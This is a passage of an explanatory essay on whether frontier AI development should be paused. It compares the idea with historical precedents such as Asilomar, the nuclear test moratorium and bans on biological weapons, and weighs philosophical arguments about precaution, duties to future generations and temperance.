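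Other companies are carrying on. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and in September one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Releases don't reliably show who is slowing down, since Anthropic launched two models in the same month as its delay. But if Google keeps training while Anthropic waits, frontier AI will still advance, and the six-week delay will make only Anthropic's models safer.

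Amodei responds that there can be a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices because employees and customers come to expect them. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI adopted embedded evaluators within days of Anthropic, and Microsoft published a perplexity score soon after OpenAI did. But those were relatively small steps, and a company that copied Anthropic's delay would lose six weeks.

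## Has dangerous research been held back before?

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted weeks, and each applied to only one company. Scientists and governments have held back other dangerous work for months, years or decades, and people on both sides of the AI debate cite this history. Some say technology cannot be stopped, while others point to the biologists who suspended their own experiments in 1974 and met the next year at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to agree on how to resume them.

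### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. The biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg held off because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

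In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that science would lose some worthwhile experiments.

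The pause lasted seven months. The National Library of Medicine describes it as "universally observed", although nobody checked compliance. At Asilomar in February 1975, the participants voted by show of hands to let most of the research resume under precautions that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. The most dangerous experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Many also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The dangers turned out to be small, and the NIH relaxed the rules within a few years. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

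### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

The next case involved rivals who did not trust one another. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. On 31 October the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. Apart from two Soviet explosions in the first few days, none of the three tested for almost three years. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in 1960.

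Each side could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but seismographs could not reliably distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The negotiators therefore argued about inspections. In *Statement by the Prime Minister*, Australia's Robert Menzies set out the terms that the United States and Britain offered in March 1961. They would reduce monitoring stations on Soviet territory from 21 to 19, and on-site inspections from a fixed 20 to possibly 12, depending on how many suspicious tremors there were. The Soviet government wanted no more than three inspections a year.

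On 1 September 1961, weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. It exploded more than 50 devices by early November, including the largest bomb in history, so it must have been preparing while the talks continued. The United States tested again two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. The Japan Times' *Threat of nuclear tests hasn't died* (2011) reports that weapons establishments had pushed hard from the start to resume testing. But Moore's archival study, *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found that British ministers were very reluctant and that neither the armed forces nor the atomic scientists lobbied strongly.

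The moratorium ended much as the overhang objection predicts. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. But the fallout alarmed the public, and according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* this alarm forced the governments back to negotiations. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It allowed underground tests, so it needed no inspectors. More than two-thirds of all nuclear tests took place after the treaty, so it reduced the fallout far more than it slowed the arms race.

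### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union. His government doubted the weapons were much use to a country that already had nuclear ones, and feared they would mainly help poorer enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

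The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

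Even so, the United States did not restart its own programme when it began to suspect cheating. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, it preferred to stop regardless of what its rival did, because it had given up so little. The convention is still in force and still has no inspectors. Negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

### Heritable genome editing

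Changes to the DNA of an embryo can pass to every later generation. Most scientists have long considered such changes too dangerous to try in people, and 70 countries prohibit them (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, on embryos that became twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A journalist found the trial in a public registry only after the girls had been born. Several American scientists had known of He's plans but had not made them public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

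In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 colleagues, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on creating babies this way. It would last for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and would not stop laboratory research. Afterwards a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally, assessed whether the use was justified and found broad support among its people. Countries would join by a voluntary pledge. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR, did not sign, and governments never collectively adopted the moratorium. Most kept their own bans, and the only further birth confirmed is that of a third child from He's project.

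That restraint is now under more pressure. Hunt describes two new studies that edited human embryos using base editing, which can change a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that she considered embryo editing "a non-starter" six years ago but now thinks it could become possible as a treatment. At least two American startups are working towards it, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). One of them, Origin Genomics, tests its editing tools on stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases. Using edited embryos to create babies remains illegal in the United States, but the company's chief executive, Cathy Tie, says it may be time to reconsider. If editing becomes safe, anyone who still wants a ban will have to rely on ethical objections,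 such as the fear of "designer babies".

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. Their proteins, for example, are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise molecules by shape, so they might fail to stop it.

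In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism, and gave their reasons in a 299-page technical report. Several had regarded mirror life as a long-term scientific goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Two of them had started work on a mirror cell around 2018. Adamala and Glass now say in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that the work should not continue unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable. This amounts to a conditional ban, which would still let researchers make individual mirror molecules for medicines.

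Their case has critics. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that some researchers think it unwise to call for a moratorium before anyone knows whether mirror life is feasible. An immunologist quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) wanted more discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs that might work. British government advisers pointed out that a reversed structure might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Settling these questions by testing a mirror bacterium would require making one first.

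Official action on mirror life has been patchy so far. A UNESCO committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports. The strongest measure is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, which forbids federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and a review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that it does not. A researcher who fails to report dangerous work can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not bind laboratories that take no federal money, and extending it to them would require a new law. It also leaves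 purely computational design mostly unrestricted. As of September, no government had passed a law against mirror life, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The same policy covers other dangerous work on pathogens, and some scientists complain it is too vague. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Rules on dangerous AI research could similarly stop harmless work if governments write them in a hurry.

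### How frontier AI compares

| Case | Who had to stop | Cost of entry | Could outsiders see a violation? | Commercial value given up | Agreement among scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small community of laboratories | Low for a trained biologist | Not easily, but colleagues knew one another's work | None yet | Broad, with protests |
| Nuclear tests | Three states | Very high | Yes in the atmosphere; often not for small underground tests | Almost none | Divided |
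| Biological weapons | Every state that joined | Moderate for a state | Hardly at all | None | Broad support for the ban |
| Heritable genome editing | Researchers and clinics worldwide | Fairly low | Usually only if somebody talks | Small so far, but growing | Broad that it is not yet safe; divided on a moratorium |
| Mirror life | A few research groups | High, with many problems unsolved | Uncertain | Little, if mirror molecules stay legal | Broad, though some call it premature |
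| Frontier AI | A few companies, mainly in two countries | Very high, but falling for any given capability | Probably for large training runs; hardly for research | Enormous | Deeply divided |

Nuclear testing is the closest match to frontier AI development in the number of actors, the cost of entry and visibility. A large training run is hard to hide, like an atmospheric test, while a small run or a better algorithm is more like an underground test. The negotiators of 1963 banned the tests they could detect and allowed underground ones, and a treaty that capped training compute without restricting research would do much the same.

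The Soviet biological programme is a closer match for research inside AI companies. Biopreparat could hide weapons work behind vaccines because the two used similar equipment and skills. Safety and capabilities research also overlap, so an inspector in an AI laboratory would have similar difficulty telling them apart. A defector, Pasechnik, exposed Biopreparat. His role supports the proposals to protect whistleblowers and place evaluators inside companies, though he defected 14 years after the convention came into force.

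The restraint on genome editing also resembles a pause in AI because both depend partly on the claim that the technology isn't safe yet, and that claim weakens as tools improve. This is how a conditional ban should work if the evidence is good. But the people who most want to produce the evidence often stand to profit from it, as Origin Genomics would from safe embryo editing and AI companies would from proof that a new model is safe.

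AI differs from the earlier cases most in its commercial value. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) reported that there had been "no practical application" of the new techniques, although the organisers expected some. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. A pause in AI would hold back companies that already have products, investors and customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks mirror life is easier to prevent than nuclear weapons were for a similar reason, since nobody has made it and most accounts find little benefit in it. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet either, but developers are approaching it by improving systems that people already pay for.

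AI also changes faster than biology. According to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, most experts think mirror organisms are one to three decades away, which leaves time to debate rules. The biologists of 1974 took seven months to meet and agree on terms, and an American AI pause of that length could use up the country's lead over China.

### Can technology be stopped?

Biologists stopped a promising line of research, three nuclear powers stopped testing, and the United States gave up a whole class of weapons, so the claim that technology can't be stopped is false if taken literally. A more defensible version is that somebody will eventually develop anything useful enough, however many others refuse. The Amish, for example, turn down technologies for themselves without stopping anyone else from using them. Recombinant DNA research fits this version well, since it resumed within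 a year and became an industry.

Mirror life is weak evidence either way, because nobody could make it today. Heritable genome editing is a better counterexample. The basic tools have existed for more than a decade, many parents want to avoid passing on a disease, and only He Jiankui has used the tools to create children. But most couples who carry an inherited disease can instead have a clinic test their embryos and implant an unaffected one. Without that alternative, the pressure to allow editing would be much greater. Anyone who wants AI companies to accept a long pause should therefore ask what the companies and their customers could have instead, such as the applied tools that Fist and Khan would continue to develop.

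A temporary pause can succeed even if the more defensible version of the claim is true, because it only has to last until the work it makes time for is done. The recombinant DNA pause lasted that long. The nuclear moratorium lasted much longer but collapsed before a treaty was reached. These cases give much less support to the halt of several decades that Yudkowsky and Soares want. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted half a century, but one of its main parties cheated on a huge scale for much of that time. The other parties survived because a secret stock of anthrax did not decide the Cold War, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, a single successful violation of a halt could kill everyone.

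### Can scientists regulate themselves?

Asilomar is evidence that scientists can stop voluntarily for a short time, before anyone has much money at stake. It is weaker evidence that they can make lasting rules by themselves. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the guidelines. Even so, in 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. They later destroyed the material.

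Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed a law regulating recombinant DNA research in 1977. The National Library of Medicine credits scientists with regulating themselves and says that none of the laws proposed during the 1970s passed, which is true of Congress but overlooks Cambridge. In 1976 the city council suspended some of the experiments and asked a group of residents, most of them not scientists, to review the risks. The residents recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, which the council made law the next year. The public evidently had not left the matter to the scientists at Asilomar, and its representatives reached a moderate decision.

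Historians and other scholars have criticised who took part in the Asilomar conference. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, says that attendance was by invitation. The guests were mostly people the session chairs chose, people doing or planning the research under discussion, and experts on its hazards. Of the 155 participants, 21 came from the news media. The organisers did not seek official government representatives. Senator Edward Kennedy complained soon afterwards that scientists were making public policy in private.

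The agenda was narrow too. The conference had a session on ethical and legal concerns, but its recommendations dealt with preventing laboratory accidents. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that scientists had turned a broad political question into a technical one that they could answer themselves, and had left aside what the technology was for. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha made a related criticism in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), when some scientists wanted to use Asilomar as a model for gene editing. The conference also left out biological weapons, which looks especially bad in hindsight because the Soviet weapons programme was beginning to use genetic engineering at around that time. The participants didn't discuss how to monitor compliance either, and the organisers attached their own outline afterwards.

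The organisers could fairly reply that a four-day meeting had to leave something out, and that a narrow question helped them reach an agreement that worked. AI companies that set their own limits would have a similar reason to concentrate on technical safety, where they know most, and leave out who owns the systems and who loses work. They would also lack two things that helped in 1975: an agreement among the field's leaders to stop, and a single funder that could cut off those who carried on. Governments that controlled the supply of chips could do something similar to cutting off funding.

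## What reasons for restraint have philosophers given?

The biologists who suspended their experiments in 1974 admitted that nobody had demonstrated the danger. Philosophers have tried to work out when it is reasonable to hold back without such proof. Some look for a rule for decisions under uncertainty, while others start from duties to future people, the dangers of power itself, or the character of whoever is deciding.

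### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. German environmental policy used an early version in the mid-1970s. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak version, under which governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage might be serious or irreversible. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in Wisconsin in 1998, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. They wanted precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment and put the burden of proof on the activity's proponents.

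The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguishes four versions. The last column of the table adds the AI proposal that each most resembles.

| Version | What it says | Similar AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty is no reason to refuse to regulate | Compulsory incident reports |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity well below the level at which harm might begin | The low compute cap in Scher and colleagues' treaty |
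| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards unless the activity poses no appreciable risk | Amodei's rule that safeguards must keep up with capabilities |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk | The Statement on Superintelligence |

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted the weak versions of the principle as a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before acting. He rejected the strong form, which requires regulation of any possible risk even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He argued that it gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or safety. Applied to AI, the strong form would forbid both continuing development, which might kill everyone, and pausing it, which might delay a cure for cancer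 or help a reckless rival.

Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks. People feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. For example, a reader who has just heard about the Hugging Face attack can picture a swarm of rogue agents, but nobody can name the patients a delayed medicine would have saved.

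*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the principle as a rule about who must produce evidence. If companies have to show that a product is safe, they have a reason to research its dangers. Regulators already treat new medicines this way without being paralysed. This is a good answer to the charge that the principle gives no guidance, but it doesn't show that the evidence is worth waiting for, since patients can also die while a regulator considers a useful drug.

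#### Gardiner's narrower version

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the principle by limiting it to a small set of cases. He began with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose option A means either getting $100 or being shot, and option B means either getting $50 or being slapped on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should choose B.

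As a general rule, maximin is absurdly timid, because it ignores likelihoods even when people know them. Gardiner therefore applied it only under four conditions, the first three of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
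3. The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called AI "a prime example" of a technology that calls for a maximin strategy. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because scientists still disagree about AI's threat to humanity, international law could in theory require precautionary regulation. But each of Gardiner's conditions for using maximin is open to dispute when the precaution is a pause.

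The lack of reliable probabilities is the easiest condition to defend. The numbers that surveys and executives supply are only opinions. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that a political scientist could be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on it. Sunstein quotes this in a later article, *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, which also discusses cases where people know only a range. If everyone agreed that a year's pause would reduce the risk of extinction by somewhere between 0.5 and 5 percentage points, pausing would be justified, because the whole range is above the earlier break-even figure of 0.38. If the range started at zero, this comparison would not show whether to pause. Anyone who treats Amodei's 25% as a reliable estimate should calculate expected losses rather than use maximin.

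The condition that we care little about the gains is much harder to accept. Sunstein objects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Bostrom's 2026 comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery also challenges this condition because, as Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) puts it, the status quo isn't safe either. Supporters of a pause can reply that a short one only postpones the gains, at least for society as a whole. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition instead to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could compensate for them. Extinction is a good candidate, but that reading would also support very long delays.

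Extinction is plainly unacceptable, but a pause doesn't rule it out. Suppose extinction counts as −1,000 and a year's delay as −4, roughly the ratio behind the 0.38% figure. A pause could turn out in four ways:

| | Extra research prevents a disaster | AI was safe all along | Disaster happens either way | The pause causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Pause for a year | −4 | −4 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

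Maximin can't choose between these options, because the worst outcome of both is −1,000. It would favour a permanent worldwide ban that nobody broke, which also suits the condition about unacceptable outcomes. But people would then have to give up the gains for good, which is when they are least likely to "care little" about them, so the condition about gains suits a short pause instead.

Another rule, minimax regret, handles a temporary pause better. Regret here is how far a result falls short of the best one available in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Without the last column, the greatest regret is 996 for continuing and 4 for pausing, so the rule strongly favours a pause. With the last column, the greatest regret for pausing rises to 1,000, and the rule narrowly favours continuing.

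The advice therefore depends on which disasters are realistic. LeCun would question those in the first column, since he doubts that present methods lead to human-level AI. Belrose, who expected a pause to do net harm, would insist that those in the last column are realistic. The philosopher David Resnik suggests that a threat is plausible when scientific arguments support it, even if it is very improbable. By that test, the disasters in both columns are probably plausible, and Sunstein's objection would still apply in a milder form.

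*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs an argument that AI is dangerous only because of human failings, so society should work on those failings and needn't devote much effort to scenarios of AI takeover. The paper notes that the last step is debatable. The argument hardly counts against pausing, because haste is one of the relevant failings and a pause is one way to reduce it.

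*There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's whole approach, arguing that no single decision rule can capture precaution. It looks instead to the varied practices people use in navigation. A captain in fog might slow down and post a lookout without ranking any worst cases, which seems closer to pacing AI development than to halting it.

### Jonas on duties to future people

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought modern technology had made earlier ethics inadequate. In his 1973 essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he wrote that all previous ethics had assumed a fixed human condition and a narrow range of human action. A person could judge an act by its effects on those nearby. But modern industry can poison a river for generations, and the people who will need the water cannot object because they do not exist yet.

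His book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, builds an argument on this change:

1. People can now permanently damage the conditions of life for everyone who comes after them.
2. Their power to do this has outgrown their ability to predict the results.
3. Whoever has power over something vulnerable is responsible for it, as a parent is for a newborn baby, even if it can give nothing in return.
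4. Nobody may therefore gamble with the existence of humanity, or with what makes a life human.
5. When forecasts about such a gamble conflict, the bad forecast should count for more than the good one.

Jonas called this habit of attending to bad forecasts a "heuristics of fear". He thought people often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it. Since nobody has experienced the ruin of humanity, people have to make an effort to picture it.

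Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity is stricter than most versions of the precautionary principle. The Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his rule that humanity as a whole must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action". People may risk their own lives, and Jonas allowed that a statesman might risk a nation to save it from something worse. But he did not think the hope of a better life could justify risking everyone.

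This gives Jonas an answer to Bostrom. Risky surgery may make sense for people who will otherwise die, but humanity isn't dying, because new people are born as others die. On Jonas's view, building a superintelligence that might kill everyone would be permissible only if humanity faced a comparable threat without it. Scott Alexander's fear that a world without AI may die out would therefore matter a great deal, unlike Amodei's hope of curing most diseases.

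Jonas also wanted to protect what makes a life human, so showing that AI won't kill anyone would not have satisfied him. A system that kept everyone healthy and comfortable but made all their important decisions could still violate his rule.

His critics have attacked nearly every step of his argument. John Harris and Søren Holm objected in 2002 that giving extra weight to evidence of harm distorts people's picture of the world and eventually causes harm itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a good reply, that regulators and scientists have different aims. A regulator can believe the chance of catastrophe is 5% and still demand strong protection against it, without pretending the chance is 50%.

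Another difficulty is that delay could also cause harm. Jonas can set aside lost profits and even lost cures, because neither threatens humanity as a whole. But if humanity might also wipe itself out in a nuclear war that AI could have prevented, his rule doesn't determine which forecast of disaster to heed. Applying the rule also requires a way to tell reasonable fears from baseless ones. Ferguson, in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, uses the example of a child afraid of monsters under the bed, whose fear doesn't fit the facts. LeCun might say that fear of superintelligence doesn't fit the facts either.

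Jonas believed that the duty to preserve humanity has a basis in nature. Living things strive to go on existing, which he took to show that life is good, and only humans can take responsibility for it. Many philosophers deny that a duty can follow from a fact about what living things do. But most people already accept that future generations matter, so they could accept the rest of his argument without his philosophy of nature.

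The political objection is more serious. Jonas suspected that an authoritarian government could impose sacrifices for the future more easily than a democracy, and he considered whether leaders might deceive the public for its own good. Sympathetic readers read these passages as warnings about what could happen if free societies act too late. Even so, a rule that forbids weighing one danger against other concerns gives a government an excuse for almost anything. Belrose had the same worry about a global pause.

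### Refusing power

Jonas objected to risking humanity on a dangerous technology. Two of his contemporaries thought people should sometimes turn down a technology even when it works as intended.

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant thinker, used the word "technique" for all methods that people adopt because they are the most efficient. In *The Technological Society* (1954) he argued that technique had become a force of its own. Once a more efficient method exists, everyone feels obliged to use it, and people stop asking what it is for. In later work he proposed an ethics of "non-power", which meant choosing not to do everything one can. This differs from powerlessness because someone practicing non-power could build a powerful machine but decides not to.

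Ellul's description fits the reason both governments give for continuing with AI, which is that the other one will. It also creates a problem for his remedy, because if competition pushes everyone towards the most efficient method, those who refuse will lose influence to those who don't. Ellul knew this and still thought refusal worthwhile because it showed that people remained free. That might persuade an engineer to resign, but a government that fears a rival's superintelligence wants to know whether its restraint will work.

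Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born social critic and former priest, wanted limits that a whole society would choose. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) he argued that a tool, which for him could include a school system or a hospital, often helps people up to a point and then begins to work against them. His best-known example comes from *Energy and Equity* (1974). He reckoned that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car, looking after it and earning the money to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. His real speed was therefore

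7,500 / 1,600 ≈ 4.7 miles per hour

which is hardly faster than walking. He couldn't simply go back to walking, however, because planners had spread homes and jobs out to suit cars. Illich called this a "radical monopoly": the tool had driven out other ways of meeting the same need. He proposed a speed limit at about the pace of a bicycle.

Illich's figures leave out journeys that are worthwhile only at speed, such as an ambulance ride, and a low limit on any technology may harm poor people more than those who already have what they need. His idea of a radical monopoly is still useful in the AI debate, because if employers redesign every job around AI systems, people who would rather work without them will lose that choice. Today's models are capable enough for this, so a pause in training larger ones wouldn't prevent it. An Illich-style limit would restrict where people use AI, and it would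 stay in place even if researchers solved the alignment problem.

#### Bill Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this kind of thinking to Silicon Valley with an essay in Wired, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to a chance meeting in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines.

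Joy thought these technologies were worse than nuclear weapons in two ways. Their products might copy themselves, so one accident could spread without limit, and a small group might be able to use them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories. He concluded that people should give up research in the most dangerous areas, and with it some kinds of knowledge. He cited America's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, and wanted scientists to take an oath against working on weapons of mass destruction.

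Max More, a philosopher who promotes using technology to extend human abilities, replied within weeks in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He accused Joy of ignoring earlier work on these dangers and called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic. Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers but thought a broad ban would require a totalitarian state and push the research underground. He preferred narrow bans, for example on machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and more work on defences. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, objected that Joy had extrapolated from the machines alone and left out society, which usually changes a technology as it spreads.

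Brown and Duguid have been right so far about nanotechnology, which hasn't produced the self-copying machines Joy feared. Kurzweil's argument is harder to apply to frontier AI. Joy worried about technologies that need no large facilities, but training a frontier model takes enormous ones. As long as that remains true, a ban would need less intrusive policing. The secret Soviet programme makes Joy's precedent weaker than he made it sound.

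### Delay as a harm

More later turned his objections into a rival to the precautionary principle, the "proactionary principle", which he first published in 2004. It starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate. More argued that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should rely on science, not popular fears, and consider the restriction's drawbacks, including lost opportunities. The restriction should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm, and its expected benefits should outweigh its drawbacks.

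A pause could still pass More's test easily if a year's work on safety would cut the risk of extinction by a percentage point. The main difference from Wingspread is who has to prove their case. When neither side can, the technology stops under Wingspread's rule but continues under More's. More also asks for a calculation of expected benefits, which requires the probabilities that Gardiner assumes nobody has.

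In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed the precautionary principle among the ideas he considers enemies of progress. He also wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and that deaths a blocked AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

Most people see a moral difference between killing someone and failing to invent the medicine that would have saved them. Even for those who see none, Andreessen's claim that delaying a life-saving system is murder also supports caution, because releasing a system that kills people must then be at least as bad. The choice again depends on how many deaths to expect on each side, and Andreessen gives no estimate of the risk from AI.

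His case is stronger on nuclear power, which he thinks precaution wrongly held back. Elster used nuclear power as an example of a technology that justifies maximin, and Gardiner used genetically modified crops. Sunstein writes that both examples now "look badly out of date". Even careful defenders of precaution misjudged what to be cautious about, which is a reason to build regular reviews into any pause.

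### Temperance and practical wisdom

Aristotle would have regarded the habits of always hurrying and always holding back as faults. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes a virtue as a settled disposition between two faults, as courage is between cowardice and rashness. Someone with the virtue of temperance enjoys the pleasures of food, drink and sex in the right amount and does not crave more.

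Practical wisdom is the ability to judge the right amount and to deliberate well about what makes a whole life go well. Aristotle thought it needed experience, which is why he said young people could be good at mathematics but not yet wise. No formula can replace it, because the right choice depends on the circumstances.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, applies these ideas in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), drawing on Confucian and Buddhist ethics as well as Aristotle. She argues that technology now changes too quickly and unpredictably for fixed rules to keep up, so people need character traits that would serve them well in any likely future. Her 12 virtues include self-control, humility and courage. By self-control she means learning to want what is good for one's life, including when choosing among the new things technology offers. Someone with this virtue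 might use an AI system for one task and turn it down for another without feeling deprived.

Vallor has also warned that automation can cause moral "deskilling". People acquire practical wisdom by making decisions and living with the results, so a person who hands hard decisions to a machine gets less practice. According to an article from the National University of Singapore (NUS 2026), if widespread use of AI is already weakening the judgement of people who will later run the institutions that govern it, stopping new models won't help, because "You cannot pause your way to better human judgment." That is a fair warning about relying on a pause alone, but faster progress would give those people even less time to learn, and they could use a pause to gain experience with existing systems.

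### Can a personal virtue justify a public rule?

It might be admirable for an executive to be temperate about power, but it doesn't follow that a government should force a company to stop. Aristotle would have had little difficulty with that step, since he thought good laws train citizens in good habits. Many people today would object that the state shouldn't try to improve anyone's character, especially when citizens disagree about what a good life is.

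The philosopher Per Sandin has proposed a version of the precautionary principle that connects the two, under which people should do only what "a cautious agent would perform in the circumstances". He thinks this avoids Sunstein's objection, because a cautious person wouldn't choose a precaution that did more harm than good. Courts already use a similar standard in negligence cases, asking what a reasonable person would have done. But they usually apply it after an accident, when they can see what went wrong, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a case. A regulator would have to apply the standard beforehand, and Amodei and Yudkowsky, who both consider themselves cautious, would give that regulator different advice.

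Companies and states don't have characters in the way people do, though their procedures can play a similar part. Aristotle distinguished the temperate person, who doesn't want too much, from the self-controlled person, who wants too much but resists. A company whose investors expect rapid growth can at best be self-controlled. Its restraint depends on rules and on staff who will enforce them, and may give way under pressure, as Anthropic's commitment to pause did in February 2026. The company might answer that pausing while others continue would achieve nothing, and that a wise agent changes a bad policy. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it is acting wisely or giving in to temptation, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the company.

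A law against reckless AI development is easier to defend as protection for other people than as a way to improve developers' character. Speed limits, for example, apply to calm drivers as well as impatient ones, and are not usually justified as a way to make drivers virtuous. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) defend precaution on political grounds in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*. That approach suits AI because a government imposing a pause would have to give reasons that citizens with different ideas of a good life could accept.

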